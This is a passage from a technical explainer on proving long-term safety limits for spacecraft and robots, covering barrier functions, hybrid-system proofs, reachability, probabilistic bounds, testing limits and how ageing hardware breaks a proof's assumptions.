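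Engineers should therefore prove the limit for the weakest braking they expect at the end of the mission. The proof then covers the earlier years too, because braking harder than B makes h rise. However, the craft must approach more slowly. With B = 0.015, the highest safe speed at 100 metres is 1.73 m/s. The worst value is sometimes harder to choose, because a craft becomes lighter as it burns fuel, so the same thrust slows it more. The safest assumption combines worn thrusters with full tanks, although that combination may never occur.

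A computer also makes decisions at intervals, and the craft keeps moving in between. If the interval is T seconds, the craft may coast until the next decision only if

d ≥ vT + v²/(2B),

since it will cover vT metres before it can begin to brake. With T = 10 seconds and B = 0.015, the highest safe speed at 100 metres falls again, to just under 1.59 m/s.

In *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021) study the general problem and show that meeting the inequality h' ≥ −α(h) only at the moments of decision does not guarantee safety, but that adding a margin restores the guarantee. The margin in an older method grows exponentially with T, while theirs grows in proportion to T. They at least halve their margin by accounting for how fast h' itself can change. Too large a margin can make a mission impossible. In their simulations, including one of a spacecraft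 turning to a new orientation, the smaller margins allowed manoeuvres that the older one ruled out.

*Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) similarly adds a margin at least as large as the most h can change in one interval. That amount is also proportional to T, so halving the interval halves the margin needed.

A real docking has to end in contact, not a stop just short of it. If the port can withstand a contact speed of c, the condition becomes

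h = d − (v² − c²)/(2B) ≥ 0,

which at d = 0 means v ≤ c. Breeden and Panagou (2021), in *Guaranteed Safe Spacecraft Docking with Control Barrier Functions*, use a condition of this kind and add disturbances of limited size, such as air drag. If a disturbance can push the craft forward with an acceleration of up to w, the craft can count on braking of only B − w.

If a controller plans for the worst disturbance and it doesn't come, the craft brakes more than it needs to and may never reach the port. Breeden and Panagou design a controller that guarantees both safety and contact. The gap between the slowest and fastest acceptable contact speeds must be more than twice the largest error that disturbances can add directly to the closing speed. They tested the controller in simulations of landing on an asteroid and docking in low Earth orbit. Disturbances with no fixed maximum, such as random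 noise, require bounds on probability instead.

### Combining decisions and motion in one proof

Engineers call a system that combines separate decisions with continuous motion a *hybrid system*. *Differential dynamic logic* (dL), which the computer scientist André Platzer developed from the late 2000s, is a logic for proving claims about hybrid systems. It describes a system as a short program that can contain differential equations. For the docking craft, the program is:

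1. If d ≥ vT + v²/(2B), choose either b := 0 or b := B. Otherwise, b := B.
2. Set a timer: t := 0.
3. Follow d' = −v, v' = −b, t' = 1 for any length of time, as long as v ≥ 0 and t ≤ T.
4. Go back to the first instruction, any number of times.

In dL, [program] P means that P is true after every possible run of the program. The claim to prove is that if h ≥ 0 and v ≥ 0 at the start, then [program] d ≥ 0. The motion in the third instruction may end at any moment, so the claim also covers every moment between decisions. The program may repeat any number of times, so the claim has no time limit.

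The proof uses a *loop invariant*, which is an inductive invariant for whole rounds of the program. Here it is h ≥ 0 and v ≥ 0, and there are two cases to check:

- If the craft brakes, h' = 0, so h stays where it was.
- If the craft coasts, its speed is constant and d falls by at most vT. The test in the first instruction ensured that d was at least vT + v²/(2B), so h is still at least 0.

A theorem prover such as KeYmaera X can check this argument. It has a rule that uses rates of change to handle the braking case without solving the equations, and it reduces the rest to questions about polynomial inequalities. Algorithms can decide all such questions, but they become very slow with many variables. For harder systems, a person usually has to supply the loop invariant.

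B and T are symbols in this proof, so it holds for any positive values. If engineers lower their estimate of B from 0.02 to 0.015, they need no new proof, but they have to put the new number into the flight software. The first instruction is a *control envelope*, a rule that gives every permitted action in each state. The craft is safe whichever permitted action, braking or coasting, its planning software chooses. The restriction t ≤ T is an assumption about the computer. If a reboot delays a decision for longer than T seconds, the model no longer describes the craft.

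### Computing where the system can go

When nobody can find a suitable h or loop invariant, software can try to compute the reachable set. It starts with a set of initial states, such as every position within 25 metres of a point. It uses the equations to calculate where the whole set moves in a short time, enlarges the result to cover approximation errors and the motion in between, and then repeats from the new set. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the limit holds for the period the computation covers.

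Computed reachable sets are nearly always over-estimates, because for many systems no algorithm can compute the reachable set exactly. If an over-estimate includes an unsafe state, the system may still be safe. *Inner-approximate Reachability Computation via Zonotopic Boundary Analysis* (2024) computes sets that contain only states the system can reach, so an unsafe state in one of these sets proves that the system is unsafe.

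Over-estimates tend to grow with the time horizon, partly because of the *wrapping effect*. Suppose the states form a square 1 metre wide, the motion rotates them by 45 degrees at each step, and the software stores every set as an upright box. After one step, the true set is a square standing on its corner, and the smallest upright box around it is 1.41 metres wide. The next step rotates that whole box, including corners the system can never reach, so the software needs a larger box to contain it. After eight steps, the true set has made a full turn and is back where it began, but the box is 16 metres wide, and after ten full turns it is about 1.1 trillion metres wide.

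Smaller steps do not help. With one-degree steps, the software draws a new box 360 times in each turn, so the box grows about 480-fold.

One remedy is to use shapes that can rotate with the motion. A *zonotope* is the set of points reached by starting at a centre and adding a list of vectors, each multiplied by its own factor from −1 to 1. It can turn without growing, but each step usually adds vectors to the list, so the software eventually has to replace the shape with a simpler one. *RAZeR* (2026) points out that repeatedly replacing the shape with a box brings back the wrapping effect, so it evaluates each simplification by its effect on later steps as well as its immediate effect. *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (2022) uses the error from each step to bound the total error, which lets the software adjust its own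 settings.

These methods make longer horizons practical. A finite computation can also give a guarantee with no time limit if it shows that a system starting anywhere in a set of states will be back in that set after a fixed time. Suppose a satellite must stay within 5 metres of a fixed point. Ignoring velocity for simplicity, its controller halves any position error each hour, while disturbances and the computation's over-estimates together add at most 1 metre. If the satellite starts within 3 metres of the point, it is within 2.5 metres an hour later. That is still within 3 metres, so the same computation applies to every later hour. If the computation also shows that the satellite stays within 5 metres during the hour, the limit holds permanently.

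The set of states within 3 metres is in effect an inductive invariant, with each step lasting an hour. The argument works only if the equations and the bound on disturbances are the same every hour and the controller shrinks errors faster than the computation adds them. Without the halving, the uncertainty would grow by a metre an hour and reach almost 88 kilometres in ten years.

### A spacecraft rendezvous

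In *Verifying safety of an autonomous spacecraft rendezvous mission*, Chan and Mitra (2017) computed reachable sets for a 500-kilogram craft, the chaser, as it approaches a target in geostationary orbit. Its thrusters provide up to 10 newtons in each direction, so its maximum acceleration is 0.02 m/s², the same as in the docking example. The controller has one setting for distances between 1,000 and 100 metres and another below 100 metres. At close range the chaser must move at less than 5 cm/s and stay inside a cone where it has a line of sight to the target.

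They also required *passive safety*, meaning that the chaser must not hit the target if it loses power and drifts. In the simplified equations that Chan and Mitra use, an error of 1 millimetre per second in the chaser's speed along the orbit makes the unpowered chaser drift about 260 metres a day relative to the target. The set of possible positions therefore keeps growing and never maps into itself.

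Chan and Mitra chose a horizon of about 4.5 hours, based on how long such manoeuvres typically take. The computed sets contained no unsafe states for any starting position within 25 metres of a chosen point and a power failure at any time between 120 and 125 minutes. They used three programs, which gave similar results and took from a few seconds to about ten minutes. The proof covers one approach, up to a few metres from the target, but not the docking.

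Adding thrust to the model as a separate pair of quantities that drive the motion made the over-estimates much larger, although the equations meant the same as before. The software over-estimated the thrust, used that to over-estimate the position, and then used the position to over-estimate the thrust again. Rewriting the equations so that thrust no longer fed back into the motion solved the problem.

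If the power failure can happen at any point in a long interval, the drift can begin from so many states that the over-estimate becomes useless. Chan and Mitra therefore limited each computation to an interval of 5 minutes or less, so covering failures between 50 and 200 minutes would take at least 30 computations. They also found starting positions from which no failure time was safe, which means an approach should not begin there.

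### Energy and fuel

A robot that recharges its battery has to turn back while it still has enough energy to reach the charger. Ames and colleagues express this as

h = E − E_min − ρ ≥ 0,

where E is the energy in the battery, E_min is a reserve, and ρ is the energy needed to reach a charger from the robot's present position. This resembles the docking condition, with the energy for the journey in place of the stopping distance.

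For example, a rover that uses 100 joules per metre and is 600 metres from its charger needs 60,000 joules to get back. To keep a reserve of 10,000 joules, it must turn back when the battery falls to 70,000. Each metre of the return trip reduces both the battery's charge and the energy still needed by 100 joules, so h stays constant, just as it does under full braking. If the ground is softer than expected and the rover uses 120 joules per metre, it uses up the reserve and stops about 17 metres short of the charger.

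Notomista and Egerstedt (2019), in *Persistification of Robotic Tasks*, turn this idea into a controller that changes a robot's commands as little as possible while keeping the battery above a minimum. They assume the battery always drains as if the motors were at full power. The real battery therefore lasts longer than the model predicts, which protects against some modelling errors. But the modelled discharge rate no longer depends on the robot's commands, so they have to build a second function from the first, as with the distance in the docking example.

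They compared their battery model with 24 hours of measurements from a solar-powered robot, and it reproduced the general pattern of charging and discharging. They then tested the controller on exploration and surveillance tasks, in simulation and on wheeled robots at the Robotarium, a laboratory that researchers can use remotely. Ames and colleagues describe a related test there in which six robots monitored an area for much longer than one battery charge would last, avoided two other moving robots, and went to charging stations when necessary. The test is good evidence that the controller can meet these demands together, but because the batteries were simulated, it cannot show how well the model would fit a real battery after years of use.

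In *Constraint-Driven Coordinated Control of Multi-Robot Systems*, Notomista and Egerstedt (2018) argue against the simpler approach of giving a robot on a long mission a single score that rewards both progress and saved energy. Unless engineers tune the score carefully, the robot may give up its survival for a short-term gain. They add that strategies designed to be optimal depend on precise assumptions, which are likely to fail over a long deployment. A survival constraint also depends on a model, but it needs only a safe upper bound on energy use, which is easier to keep true for years than an exact prediction.

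The energy needed to get home also depends on the route. In *Energy Sufficiency in Unknown Environments via Control Barrier Functions*, Fouad, Varadharajan and Beltrame (2023) calculate it along a path that the robot plans as it explores. They model power use at speed v as m0 + m1v + m2v², where m0 is the power the robot draws when standing still. The energy per metre, which is this power divided by v, is lowest at v = √(m0/m2), so a robot that crawls home to save energy may run out sooner. They tested the method on a real rover, but they assume that obstacles do not move. If a door closes on the only short route, no controller can prevent ρ from jumping and immediately making h negative.

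A robot can satisfy the energy condition forever as long as its chargers and battery keep working as the model assumes. But suppose a spacecraft that cannot refuel has 10 kilograms of fuel and needs at least 1.2 kilograms a year to stay within its limits. It will run out within about 8.3 years, and no choice of invariant can extend the guarantee beyond that.

The exception is a system with a *safe final state*, in which it can stay within its limits without using any more fuel. Take the small satellite that must stay at least 200 metres from a space station. In the simplified equations, a satellite without thrust rises and falls around a constant average height relative to the station. If that average is 1,000 metres below the station and the satellite never rises more than 300 metres above it, the satellite stays at least 700 metres away for good. (Air drag and other small forces would need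 a separate check.)

The satellite must then always keep enough fuel to reach such an orbit. If this takes 2.5 kilograms, the satellite can work near the station for (10 − 2.5)/1.2 = 6.25 years before it has to leave. Leaving ends the inspection, but the satellite continues to obey the distance limit.

NASA's DART spacecraft shows the danger of running low on fuel near another object. According to Chan and Mitra, it used its thrusters too much during a rendezvous with another satellite in 2005 and ran out of propellant about 11 hours into a 24-hour mission. It collided with the satellite while departing.

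Whether a safe final state exists depends on the limit. A probe that must not transmit on a low battery can switch off its transmitter. A pacemaker has no safe final state if the patient's heart cannot beat without it, so any guarantee that it will keep working can hold only until its battery runs out.

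## Bounding the chance of failure when disturbances are random

The satellite in the previous section could stay within 5 metres of a fixed point permanently because each hour its controller halved any position error and everything else added at most 1 metre. But many disturbances have no obvious maximum. Engineers often model them with a normal distribution (the bell curve), in which very large values are extremely rare but possible.

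Such a model makes it impossible to guarantee safety with certainty. Suppose the controller still halves the error each hour, but each hour also brings a random push with a standard deviation of 1 metre. Even if the satellite is exactly at its fixed point, the next push has a chance of about 5.7 in ten million of moving it 5 metres or more. From anywhere else the chance is higher. The satellite's chance of obeying the limit for N hours is therefore at most (1 − 5.7 × 10⁻⁷)^N. This bound shrinks towards zero as N grows, so the satellite is certain to break the limit eventually, and its chance of doing so within ten years is at least 4.9 per cent. In *Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization*, Fochesato, Wang and colleagues (2025) make the general point that systems of this kind can stay in a bounded region for ever only if the disturbances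 are bounded.

Real disturbances are finite, so engineers could cut the distribution off at some maximum and plan for the worst case. The proof would then have to account for the largest disturbance occurring in the same direction every hour for years. Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2025), in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, call worst-case reasoning unreasonably conservative in many practical cases because it can account for trajectories that have probability zero.

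The alternative is to prove that the chance of any violation within the horizon is small. This is a much stronger guarantee than a small chance of violation at each moment. A satellite with a 99.99 per cent chance of being within its limit at any given hour would still be outside it, on average, for about nine of the 87,660 hours in ten years.

### A quantity that does not rise on average

The standard method uses a function B of the state that meets three conditions:

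- B ≥ 0 in every state.
- B ≥ 1 in every unsafe state.
- From any safe state, the expected value of B after the next step is no higher than its present value.

The chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most B₀, the starting value of B. A random quantity that meets the third condition is called a *supermartingale*. Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2024) state the bound in this form in *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* and derive it from Ville's inequality.

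To prove this bound, we can freeze B at its current value as soon as the system becomes unsafe. The frozen quantity still never rises on average, so its expected value after N steps is at most B₀. It is at least 1 in every run that has failed by then and at least 0 in every other run, so its expected value is at least the probability of having failed. That probability is therefore at most B₀. This is true for every N, so the bound has no time limit. Unlike the barrier certificates of the previous section, which could not rise on any trajectory, B may rise on some trajectories as long as it falls enough on others.

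Suppose a space telescope must point within 5 degrees of its target. Each correction halves the pointing error with probability ¾, but overshoots and doubles it with probability ¼. Let B be the error divided by 5 degrees. Its expected next value is ¾ × ½ + ¼ × 2 = 0.875 times its present value, so B is a supermartingale. If the error starts at 0.5 degrees, B₀ is 0.1, so the chance that the error ever exceeds 5 degrees is at most 10 per cent.

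The upper bound of 10 per cent is well above the true chance of failure, which is about 1.2 per cent. The telescope fails only if doublings at some point outnumber halvings by four, which takes the error from 0.5 to 8 degrees. The chance that doublings ever get one ahead is 1/3, so the chance that they ever get four ahead is (1/3)⁴. A better choice of B is (error/5)^1.585, which stays exactly constant on average and lowers the bound to 2.6 per cent.

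A high bound can therefore mean that the system is dangerous or just that nobody has found a good B. Zhi and colleagues also give conditions under which a function bounds the chance of failure from below, which can help engineers tell these two cases apart.

### Letting the quantity rise slightly

A satellite with steady random pushes is certain to fail eventually, so any bound that holds for all time must be 100 per cent. To get a useful bound for a limited time, Zhi and colleagues relax the third condition and let the expected value of B rise by up to c at each step. After N steps, the expected value of the frozen quantity is at most B₀ + cN. The rest of the argument is unchanged, so

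chance of failure within N steps ≤ B₀ + cN.

For example, take B₀ = 10⁻⁴, c = 10⁻¹⁰ and ten steps a second:

| Horizon | Steps | Upper bound on the chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 864,000 | 0.02% |
| One year | 316 million | 3.2% |
| Ten years | 3.16 billion | 32% |

After about 32 years the bound passes 100 per cent and is no longer useful. For ten years, the proof guarantees only that the chance of failure is at most 32 per cent, and the true figure may be far lower. Starting in a safer state hardly lowers this bound, because after ten years almost all of it comes from c. To guarantee at most 1 per cent over ten years, engineers would have to reduce c to about 3 × 10⁻¹².

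Fochesato and colleagues get a somewhat better bound when the controller pulls the system back strongly enough near the limit. If the expected next value of B is at most (1 − c)B + c, the chance of failure within N steps is at most 1 − (1 − B₀)(1 − c)^N. For the ten-year mission, this bound is 27 per cent.

The smallest usable value of c depends on what engineers know about the disturbances. Suppose the satellite's hourly pushes average zero and have a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. Let B = e²/25, where e is the position error in metres. Since the controller halves the error, the expected next value of B is B/4 + 0.01²/25, which makes c equal to 4 × 10⁻⁶ an hour. For a satellite that starts with no error, the better formula bounds the chance of failure over ten years at 30 per cent.

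The figure is so high because the calculation used only the average and the standard deviation of the pushes, which quite different disturbances can share. If the pushes follow a normal distribution, the error will practically never reach 5 metres. Another disturbance with the same average and standard deviation does nothing in almost every hour but, once in 250,000 hours on average, pushes the satellite 5 metres. A satellite with that disturbance has a 30 per cent chance of reaching the edge of its region within ten years. Proving a lower figure requires knowing more about rare, large pushes, which are the hardest to measure. Fochesato and colleagues use quadratic functions like this one partly because higher powers require more detailed knowledge of the distribution, which engineers often lack when they estimate it from past data.

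Zhi and colleagues also adapt k-induction, which looks back several steps and was described in the section on software. B may rise by up to c in one step, but after k steps its expected value must be no higher than before. The chance of ever failing is then at most kB₀ + k(k − 1)c/2. The proof splits the run into k interleaved sequences, each containing every k-th state, and adds up their bounds. With k = 10 and the values of B₀ and c in the table, the bound is 0.1 per cent with no time limit. This can help when B goes up and down in a short cycle, but not when the system is certain to fail eventually.

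### When a system can stay safe for ever

*Characterization and Computation of Infinite-Horizon Specifications over Markov Processes* (Tkachev and Abate, 2014) works out when permanent safety is possible for systems in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state. An *absorbing set* is a set of states that such a system has no chance of leaving once inside. For the telescope, an error of exactly zero is an absorbing set, because halving or doubling zero gives zero.

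Their theorem applies when the safe region is closed and bounded (more generally, compact) and the probabilities of the next state vary continuously with the present state. The chance of staying in the region for ever is then zero from every starting state, unless the region contains an absorbing subset.

The reason is that without an absorbing subset, there is some number of steps m within which the system has a nonzero chance of leaving the region, wherever in it the system starts. Suppose m steps take a day and the chance of staying in the region for a day is never more than 99.9 per cent. The chance of staying for ten years is then at most 0.999^3652, or 2.6 per cent, and it keeps shrinking over time. The two conditions ensure that the same daily limit applies to every state in the region.

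An elimination procedure finds the largest absorbing subset. It starts with the whole region and removes every state from which the next step has any chance of leaving the region. It then removes every state that has any chance of leading to a removed one, and so on. The states that are never removed form the subset, which is in effect an inductive invariant that holds with probability 1. If no states remain, permanent safety is impossible.

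Tkachev and Abate show that the chance of staying within the limits for ever either is zero from every starting state or can be made as close to 100 per cent as one likes by choosing the starting state. For the telescope, the chance approaches 100 per cent as the starting error approaches zero.

The theorem needs the region to be bounded. Suppose a satellite must stay at least 200 metres from a space station and is drifting away from it, subject to normally distributed pushes. Any single push could bring it back within 200 metres, so no absorbing subset exists. But such a push becomes less and less likely as the satellite gets farther away, and the satellite may well never return. The theorem does not apply here because the region "at least 200 metres away" is unbounded.

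### Small errors in the model

Since a system's permanent safety can depend on an absorbing set, a tiny modelling error can change the answer completely. Tkachev and Abate prove this with a model in which the system can stay in its region for ever. In their example, the real system behaves in the same way except that at each step, with a small probability δ, something unmodelled throws it out of the region. The model's probabilities for any single step are wrong by at most δ. But the real system's chance of staying for ever is zero, however small δ is, while the model gives a chance of up to 100 per cent.

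With δ = 10⁻⁹ and ten steps a second, the unmodelled event has a 0.09 per cent chance of happening within a day and a 96 per cent chance within ten years. The model is therefore very good for planning the next day but useless for the whole mission. Over a finite horizon, the error grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. To keep it below 1 per cent for ten years, engineers would need one-step probabilities accurate to about 3 × 10⁻¹². The same problem affects software that simplifies a model by dividing its states into a grid. Tkachev and Abate note that the error bounds of existing methods of this kind grow linearly with the horizon, so they do not extend directly to an infinite horizon.

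Some errors are less damaging. If the telescope's corrections succeed 74 per cent of the time instead of 75, B still shrinks on average and zero is still absorbing. If each correction also adds a tiny normally distributed jitter, zero is no longer absorbing, and the telescope will eventually exceed its limit. That might take far longer than any mission, but an infinite-horizon proof can't show this, so engineers would need a bound for the actual length of the mission.

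### Reducing an unlimited horizon to a limited one

When a system settles down over time, nearly all of the risk can come from its early behaviour. For any time T, the chance of ever failing is at most the chance of failing before T plus the chance of failing after it. *Unbounded-Time Safety Verification of Stochastic Differential Dynamics* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses a function that shrinks on average at a fixed rate to show that the chance of failing after T shrinks exponentially as T grows.

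For the telescope, the expected value of B falls to 87.5 per cent of its previous value with each correction, so the chance of failing after n corrections is at most 0.1 × 0.875ⁿ. After 100 corrections, this is less than two in ten million, so a separate analysis of the first 100 corrections is almost enough to bound the chance of failure for all time.

Feng and colleagues work in continuous time with *stochastic differential equations*, which add random noise to the equations of motion. The noise changes how to calculate a function's expected rate of change. If x' = −x without noise, then V = x² changes at the rate −2x². Adding noise of constant strength s makes the expected rate −2x² + s², because random movement that is equally likely in either direction increases x² on average.

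The simplest version of this method requires a function V that is never negative, is at least l in every unsafe state, and has an expected rate of change of at most −ΛV for some positive constant Λ. The chance of reaching an unsafe state at any time after T is then at most V₀/(l·e^(ΛT)), where V₀ is the expected starting value of V. If V₀/l is 0.5 and Λ is 0.1 per day, this bound falls to about one in a million after 131 days. Any finite-horizon method can then bound the risk during those 131 days.

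Feng and colleagues bound the probability of failure using a function of both time and state. Earlier, Prajna and colleagues used a supermartingale to cover unlimited time, but often got loose bounds. Steinhardt and Tedrake allowed the function's expected value to rise slightly and got much tighter bounds, but only for finite horizons. Feng and colleagues argue that their combined bound is at least as tight as Prajna's if the time T is well chosen.

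The condition on V is hard to meet. With steady noise, V = x² fails it near x = 0, where the s² term makes the expected rate of change of V positive. The method suits systems whose noise fades as they settle. It can also apply when the model covers only a limited domain, but the model's trajectories then stop at the domain's edge. The modelled risk may shrink partly for that reason, even though a real system would continue past the edge.

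Feng and colleagues find their functions by numerical optimisation and warn that rounding errors can produce a function that does not quite meet the conditions, so the result needs a separate check. Neustroev and colleagues use a neural network to find theirs, then verify it. If their function is at most α in the starting states and at least β in the unsafe ones, the system avoids the unsafe states with probability at least 1 − α/β. They also note that a proof for a model with separate time steps gives no formal guarantee for a system that moves continuously.

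### Planning with a limit on risk

So far the controller has been fixed. If a planner can choose between actions, the usual model is a *Markov decision process*, in which the probabilities of the next state depend on the current state and the chosen action. In *Quantitative Model-Checking of Controlled Discrete-Time Markov Processes*, Tkachev, Mereacre and colleagues (2014) study how to choose actions that maximise or minimise the chance of an event over unlimited time, even when the planner can use the system's whole history.

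Researchers have also used such a model over a fixed period to plan spacecraft operations for GRACE-FO, a pair of satellites that measure changes in Earth's gravity. In their model, the states describe the mission and the vehicles, and the actions are operational adjustments such as manoeuvres. Solar activity, which increases drag by heating and expanding the upper atmosphere, is random, and the thrusters' performance is uncertain. The resulting schedules maximise the scientific return while meeting the safety requirements with high probability.

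The guarantee covers only one planning period. Planners could make a new schedule with fresh data for each period, but the risks add up. If each of 120 monthly plans has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of a violation, the chance of at least one violation in ten years is at most 12 per cent.

### Whether testing can supply the probabilities

All these bounds require known probabilities. An undiscovered software error can also make the system violate the limit, even if the model of the disturbances is perfect. The error is not random, but the inputs that trigger it may be, so engineers sometimes assign software a failure rate.

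A system with a constant failure rate of λ per hour has a probability of e^(−λT) of running for T hours without failing. If λT is 3, this is about 5 per cent. A tester who sees no failures in T hours can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 3/T, a result statisticians call the *rule of three*. Showing that the rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour this way takes 3 × 10⁹ hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years.

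Less ambitious targets are also hard to verify by testing when missions are long. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the chance of failure during a mission is below 1 per cent, testers need about 300 failure-free missions, or 3,000 years of testing if each mission lasts ten years. For the same confidence in ruling out the unmodelled event, which has a probability of 10⁻⁹ per step, they would have to run the system for 9.5 years at ten steps a second without seeing the event. That is almost as long as one mission.

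In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a stricter target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets it fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait for the first failure to 114 years, but they note that such systems are usually too expensive to test more than ten copies.

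One of several possible ways around the problem is to fix errors as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first correction to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 corrections, but the 23rd error alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

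Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of the program. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and do so independently, they will rarely fail together. But Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can confirm this independence without testing for as long as before. Faster testing works for some systems. A program that receives one input a day would need only 1.32 years of testing if testers can check each input in a tenth of a second. But Butler and Finelli expect programs that receive inputs less often to do more work on each one, and flight control software typically takes ten or more inputs a second.

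Their figures assume a constant failure rate. If it changes during the mission, they say, testers must estimate it separately for each point in the mission, which takes even longer. Deep Impact had been flying for more than eight years when its software failed, and if the clock explanation is right, all that experience said nothing about the date on which it would happen. (Hardware also wears out, which changes its failure rate for a different reason.)

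Other specialists broadly agree about the limits of testing. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood concludes that the levels of reliability one can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that testing cannot validate extremely high reliability in software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* cites them and notes a tension between two parts of IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems. One part highly recommends statistical testing for software at the most demanding safety level, while the other recognises that extremely high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

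Bayesian statistics offers a partial answer by combining test results with what engineers believed beforehand. It helps little if they began by treating every failure rate as equally plausible. Under that assumption, a system that has run for ten years without failing has only a 50 per cent chance of surviving another ten. It would need a billion failure-free hours, about 114,000 years, to bring its expected failure rate down to 10⁻⁹ an hour.

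Later work, known as *conservative Bayesian inference*, starts from a more specific belief, such as 90 per cent confidence that the software has no dangerous errors at all. It makes no other assumption about the failure rate and calculates the worst result consistent with that belief. After ten failure-free years, the chance of failing in the next ten is then at most 2.6 per cent instead of 50. Reaching an expected rate of 10⁻⁹ an hour takes much less testing, but only if the initial confidence is very high:

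| Prior confidence that there are no dangerous errors | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 4,500 years |
| 99% | 420 years |
| 99.99% | 4.2 years |

Someone who claims 99.99 per cent confidence should expect to be wrong about one such program in 10,000. Testing can't supply that confidence, because the calculation needs it before testing begins. A formal proof is probably the best source, because it can exclude whole classes of error at once. However, a proof justifies no more confidence than engineers have in its assumptions.

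## The assumptions behind a proof and how years of operation break them

The guarantees in the previous sections all have the same form: if assumptions A1, A2, …, An hold throughout the mission, the safety limit holds throughout the mission. For the probe that may transmit only when its battery holds at least 20 per cent charge, the assumptions include the following:

- The charge falls by at most 2 points in any step.
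- The program reads the true charge.
- The transmitter is on only when the program has turned it on.
- The processor follows its instructions, and the memory keeps what the program stored there.
- The compiled program does what the source code says, and the proof tool accepts only valid proofs.
- A limit of 20 per cent is the right one.

A proof about the program cannot establish any of these assumptions, because they concern hardware, tools and people's intentions. Engineers need other evidence for them, mostly measurements and tests made before launch, and that evidence can go out of date.

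Suppose a proof has eight assumptions, and each independently has a 99.5 per cent chance of remaining true through any given year. The chance that all eight remain true for ten years is 0.995^80, or about 67 per cent. Even if its logic is sound, the proof then guarantees only about a 67 per cent chance that the system stays within the limit for those ten years.

The true chance may be much higher, because a limit can still hold when an assumption fails. For example, the satellite that must stay within 5 metres of a fixed point halves any position error each hour. Its proof allowed for disturbances of up to 1 metre and relied on the satellite returning to within 3 metres every hour. If the disturbances grow to 1.6 metres, a satellite that starts 3 metres away can be 3.1 metres away after an hour, so the old proof fails. But the error at the end of an hour still never exceeds 3.2 metres, because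 half of 3.2 plus 1.6 is 3.2. A new proof would succeed for disturbances of up to 2.5 metres, provided the satellite does not stray further during the hour. Engineers who know this figure can tell how much worse conditions can get before the satellite might break the limit.

### An ageing battery

The battery example has much less room for error. The program arms the transmitter if the charge is at least 24, turns it on one step later, and relies on two steps removing at most 4 points. But batteries lose capacity with age, and once this one has lost a third, equipment that used to drain 2 per cent of a full charge in one step drains 3 per cent. The charge can then fall from 24 to 21 to 18 with the transmitter on at 18, which breaks the limit. The proof contains no error, but it covers a drain of only 2 points per step.

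This fault could stay hidden for a long time, because it appears only if the charge is 24 or 25 when the program checks it and heavy drain follows. Two steps of 3 can trigger it. From 24, one such step can be enough, since the charge falls to 21 and then 19 even if the drain returns to 2 straight away.

One remedy is to replace the number 2 with a symbol D for the largest drain. The docking proof similarly used a symbol for the braking of its thrusters, which also wear out. The program arms the transmitter when b ≥ 20 + 2D, and the inductive invariant becomes "transmitter on implies b ≥ 20, and armed on implies b ≥ 20 + D". With D = 3, the program arms the transmitter at 26 instead of 24. The same proof then covers the battery's whole life, but someone must either keep measuring D or choose a value at the start that will still be large enough in the last year.

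Some ageing is regular enough to include in the model from the beginning. Plutonium-238, which powers many deep-space probes, loses half its radioactivity every 87.7 years, so a source that gives 100 watts of heat at launch gives about 92 watts ten years later. The electrical power falls faster because the devices that convert the heat also degrade, and their degradation is harder to predict.

### Disturbances, sensors and actuators

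A bound on disturbances usually comes from past measurements, which may cover less time than the mission. Air drag in low orbit depends on solar activity, which rises and falls over about 11 years, so three years of data from a quiet period are weak evidence of the drag at the peak. NASA expected its space station Skylab to stay in orbit into the 1980s, but it fell to Earth in July 1979 because the Sun was more active than forecast.

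Sensors drift too. If the probe's battery gauge reads 1 point too high, the program arms the transmitter at a true charge of 23, and the charge can then fall to 21 and 19, below the limit of 20. The probe's log would show 24, 22, 20 and no violation. Allowing for a gauge error of up to e raises the arming threshold to 20 + 2D + e, but a gauge that drifts steadily will eventually exceed any fixed allowance unless engineers can check it against something independent, such as the known charge of a full battery.

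An actuator (a device that carries out commands, such as a thruster) can fail outright. NASA's Kepler telescope had four spinning wheels to point itself and needed three of them to point precisely. One failed in July 2012 and another in May 2013, four years after launch. Engineers later resumed observations with the telescope by using the pressure of sunlight to help balance it. The physical system being controlled had changed, so a proof about the original pointing system would not have covered it.

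A new use can break an assumption even when nothing has worn out. The first Ariane 5 rocket, in 1996, reused navigation software from Ariane 4, whose engineers had correctly reasoned that, on their rocket, a value related to sideways speed would always fit into 16 bits. Ariane 5 picked up sideways speed faster, so the value overflowed, the navigation computers shut down, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds after lift-off. Deep Impact's suspected clock overflow was similar, except that the spacecraft was the same and only the date had changed.

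### Faults in memory

Proofs about software normally assume that a variable keeps its value until an instruction changes it. Radiation can break this assumption by flipping a bit. *What the Proofs Assume*, a document about the proofs of the seL4 operating-system kernel, warns that their predictions do not apply if a cosmic ray randomly changes memory. In 2010, after more than 32 years in space, Voyager 2 began to send scrambled science data. Engineers traced the problem to a single bit that had changed from 0 to 1 and fixed it by resetting the bit.

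If each bit has a one in 100 million chance of flipping on any given day, a megabyte of memory (about 8.4 million bits) will have a flip roughly every 12 days, or about 300 in ten years.

The damage depends on which bit flips. If radiation turns armed on when the battery's charge is 5, the probe is in the state the inductive proof excluded as unreachable, and the transmitter comes on one step later. The violation lasts only one step, because the program recalculates armed at every step and turns it off.

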